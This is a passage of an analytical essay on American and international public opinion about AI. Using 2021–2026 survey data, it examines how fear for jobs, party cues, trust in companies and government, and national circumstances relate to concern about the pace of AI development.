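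The survey didn't include a statement that creating AI is right regardless of the risks, so it can't show whether enthusiasts are any more willing than opponents to change their minds in response to evidence.

### Fear for one's job

The most obvious material stake an ordinary person has in AI is the risk of losing their job. In May 2026, the Economist and YouGov polled people on how worried they were that AI would replace jobs that they or their families depend on (YouGov, 2026).

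| Worry about family's jobs | Share of adults | Pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society |
|---|---|---|
| Very worried | 25% | 74% |
| Somewhat or slightly worried | 51% | 48% |
| Not worried at all | 24% | 35% |

Even if fear for jobs caused all of these large differences, removing it would lower the share of pessimists only from 51% to 35%, the share among people who aren't worried. That would leave more than two thirds of the pessimism to explain.

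Pessimism about AI may also cause the fear of job losses. People who believe that AI will be bad for the country have good reason to expect trouble at their own workplaces. The poll's figures fit this explanation just as well, since they imply that about 36% of pessimists are very worried about their families' jobs, compared with about 13% of everyone else. An anxious temperament could also produce both opinions. In the Clearer Thinking study, people who worried about jobs also tended to worry about the other risks listed, including deepfakes and armed drones.

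Older people have less to lose at work, so if fear for jobs decided views on pace, people over 65 should be the least likely to object to rapid development. In the YouGov poll they were the most likely, with 79% saying that AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of adults under 30. Yet 60% of the younger group were somewhat or very worried about jobs they rely on. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the two groups differ in many other ways, including how much they use AI. Pew's February survey found almost no difference in views on pace between age groups.

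People also seem to judge AI more by its effect on the country than on themselves. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, whereas about half of YouGov's respondents were at least somewhat worried about their own families' jobs. In the Clearer Thinking study, 43% of participants were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between people's occupations and their support for regulating AI.

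Political outlook may influence how much people fear losing work to AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 50% of employed Democrats were somewhat or very worried about losing their jobs or some of their hours to AI, compared with 32% of employed Republicans. Democrats may do more of the work that AI can take over. If they don't, part of the difference must come from how each group thinks about AI or the economy.

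To learn how much fear for jobs matters, researchers would need a measure of the threat that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. They could interview workers before and after their employer introduced AI, and compare them with people doing similar work at companies that hadn't. If this fear matters, workers whose jobs came under threat should turn against rapid development more than the others, even if both groups were equally pessimistic at the start.

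### Republicans and Democrats since 2021

The closest thing to a natural experiment on group cues is what happened to ordinary voters' views when party leaders took sides. Pew's question about concern and excitement tracks both parties over several years. The table combines figures from Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) with one from Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025), which reports that Republicans were about 15 points more concerned than Democrats in 2021. Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

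| More concerned than excited | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 46% | 31% |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% |

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) notes that the 2021 survey described AI in slightly different words. Both parties answered the same question, so the change in wording should have little effect on the gap between them.

From 2021 to 2023, concern rose by about 13 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats. That fits the information account, since ChatGPT came out during that period and people in both parties heard about it. After 2023, concern fell by 9 points among Republicans and rose by 5 among Democrats, while the national figure barely changed.

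In October 2023 President Biden, a Democrat, issued an executive order on the safe development of AI. Donald Trump, a Republican, returned to office in January 2025 and favoured rapid development, with David Sacks as his AI adviser. The group cues explanation predicts that Republicans would then tend to become calmer about AI and Democrats more worried, even if neither had learned anything new about the technology. But two surveys two years apart can't show whether opinion changed before or after Trump took office.

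Pew also asked about trust in 2024 and 2026. Gottfried and colleagues report the share of each party with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and in companies to develop it responsibly. The table below shows the Democratic figure minus the Republican one, so a positive number means Democrats were more worried or less trusting.

| Question | Earlier gap | Later gap | Change |
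|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (2023 and 2025) | −13 points | +1 point | 14 points |
| Not confident in companies (2024 and 2026) | −1 point | +12 points | 13 points |
| Not confident in the government (2024 and 2026) | −16 points | +13 points | 29 points |

The margin of error for each party in the 2026 survey was a little over 2 points, so these changes are very unlikely to be due to chance.

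Trust in the government changed the most, but that is poor evidence of group cues. A different party was running the government by 2026, and a Democrat who expected Trump to regulate AI badly had a reason to lose confidence in it. The companies were largely the same as before, so the change in trust in them is better evidence. Even so, Democrats could have had a reason to trust the companies less if they had seen technology executives become friendlier with a president they distrusted.

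Opinions of some AI companies also split by party. According to The Washington Times (2026), OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic's gap was only 1 point in 2026, despite its public quarrels with the Trump administration. If voters closely followed their leaders, Democrats should have liked Anthropic far more than Republicans did. But many people may have had no opinion of the company or never heard of the quarrels, since only 6% of adults told Pew in February that they used its chatbot, Claude.

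Republican voters have not followed their leaders in adopting the pro-progress position. YouGov found in May 2026 that 68% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats thought AI was moving too fast. In the Annenberg survey, 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a September online poll of 1,007 likely voters, 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation in AI.

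The same poll asked what Trump puts first. Among Republicans, 42% said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% weren't sure, so most may not have noticed the cue they were supposed to be following. Some of those who said safety may have assumed that a president they liked agreed with them, in which case their own opinion shaped their view of his. Since 73% of Republicans put safety first themselves, at least 15% did so while believing that Trump put innovation first.

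Many voters don't yet connect either side of the debate with a party. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in 2024, would have handled various subjects better or worse than he had, 24% said she would have handled AI regulation about the same, a larger share than for any other subject. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that voters in September 2026 trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI. Most voters nonetheless wanted the caution that Democratic voters support more strongly.

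Democrats and Republicans may now be moving further apart. In the Wisconsin survey of October 2025, 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans rated AI as very risky, or close to it, for society. Eleven months later, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called its risks very serious. The two surveys asked different questions, so the gap may have grown less than these figures suggest. But a wider gap would be plausible, because the second survey took place during an election campaign in which both parties' candidates talked about AI, when group cues should be strongest.

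*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 local elected officials in 2022 and a similar number in 2023, before national leaders had divided over AI. Support for regulating AI rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The Republicans moved towards the Democrats' position in the year that ChatGPT became famous, even though party politicians ought to be especially sensitive to party cues. Officials of both parties had similar expectations of what AI would do, and disagreed mainly about policy. A Republican may therefore fear AI as much as a Democrat does but oppose a particular rule because she distrusts regulation in general.

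An experiment could separate the effect of party cues from everything else that changed when Trump took office. Researchers would tell a random half of participants where party leaders stand on AI, then ask all participants about the pace of its development. If the cues moved opinion by about 12 points, as they did for the ballot measures Little and Nunnari studied, they could explain most of the change in each party since 2023. They would not explain the larger rise in concern that both parties shared before then.

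### Differences between countries

*Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) compares the United States with 24 other countries and finds that people in many of them are less worried about AI. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, the preference for safety over innovation was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and weaker still in India. In China it was too small to distinguish from chance.

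Temperament would have to vary enormously between countries to explain such differences. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited in 2025. Suppose the figure in another country is 30%, and a cautious temperament has a correlation of 0.3 with concern about AI, explaining 9% of the variation between individuals. If both traits follow a bell curve, the two countries differ in concern by about 0.52 standard deviations. For temperament alone to produce that difference, the average person there would have to be 0.52 ÷ 0.3, or about 1.75, standard deviations less cautious than the average American. That would make them less cautious than about 96% of Americans, which is very hard to believe of a whole nation.

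The Chinese results are also hard to explain by temperament. Support for regulating AI was among the highest in China, along with Britain and the United States, but it should have been lower if the Chinese were simply bolder than other people. Chinese respondents seem to want the government both to control AI and to develop it, so their position doesn't fit on a single scale from bold to cautious.

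Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India care more about growth because their countries have large AI industries and are at an earlier stage of development. These conditions could affect people's views through interest, if they expect to gain from that growth, or through information, if they have seen new technology improve their own lives. Group cues could also matter, because people in each country hear different things about AI from their leaders and newspapers. Strategic framing may also affect survey answers in China, where some people may hesitate to say that they disagree with government policy.

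National circumstances can't be the whole explanation either, because Americans with different backgrounds also disagree. In Pew's February survey, 41% of Asian Americans expected AI to affect them positively and 20% negatively, compared with 21% and 33% of White Americans. Asian Americans remained more optimistic after Pew controlled for gender, age, income and education. They were also much more likely to use chatbots, which could be a cause or a result of their optimism. Yet most of them, like most other Americans, thought AI was advancing too quickly.
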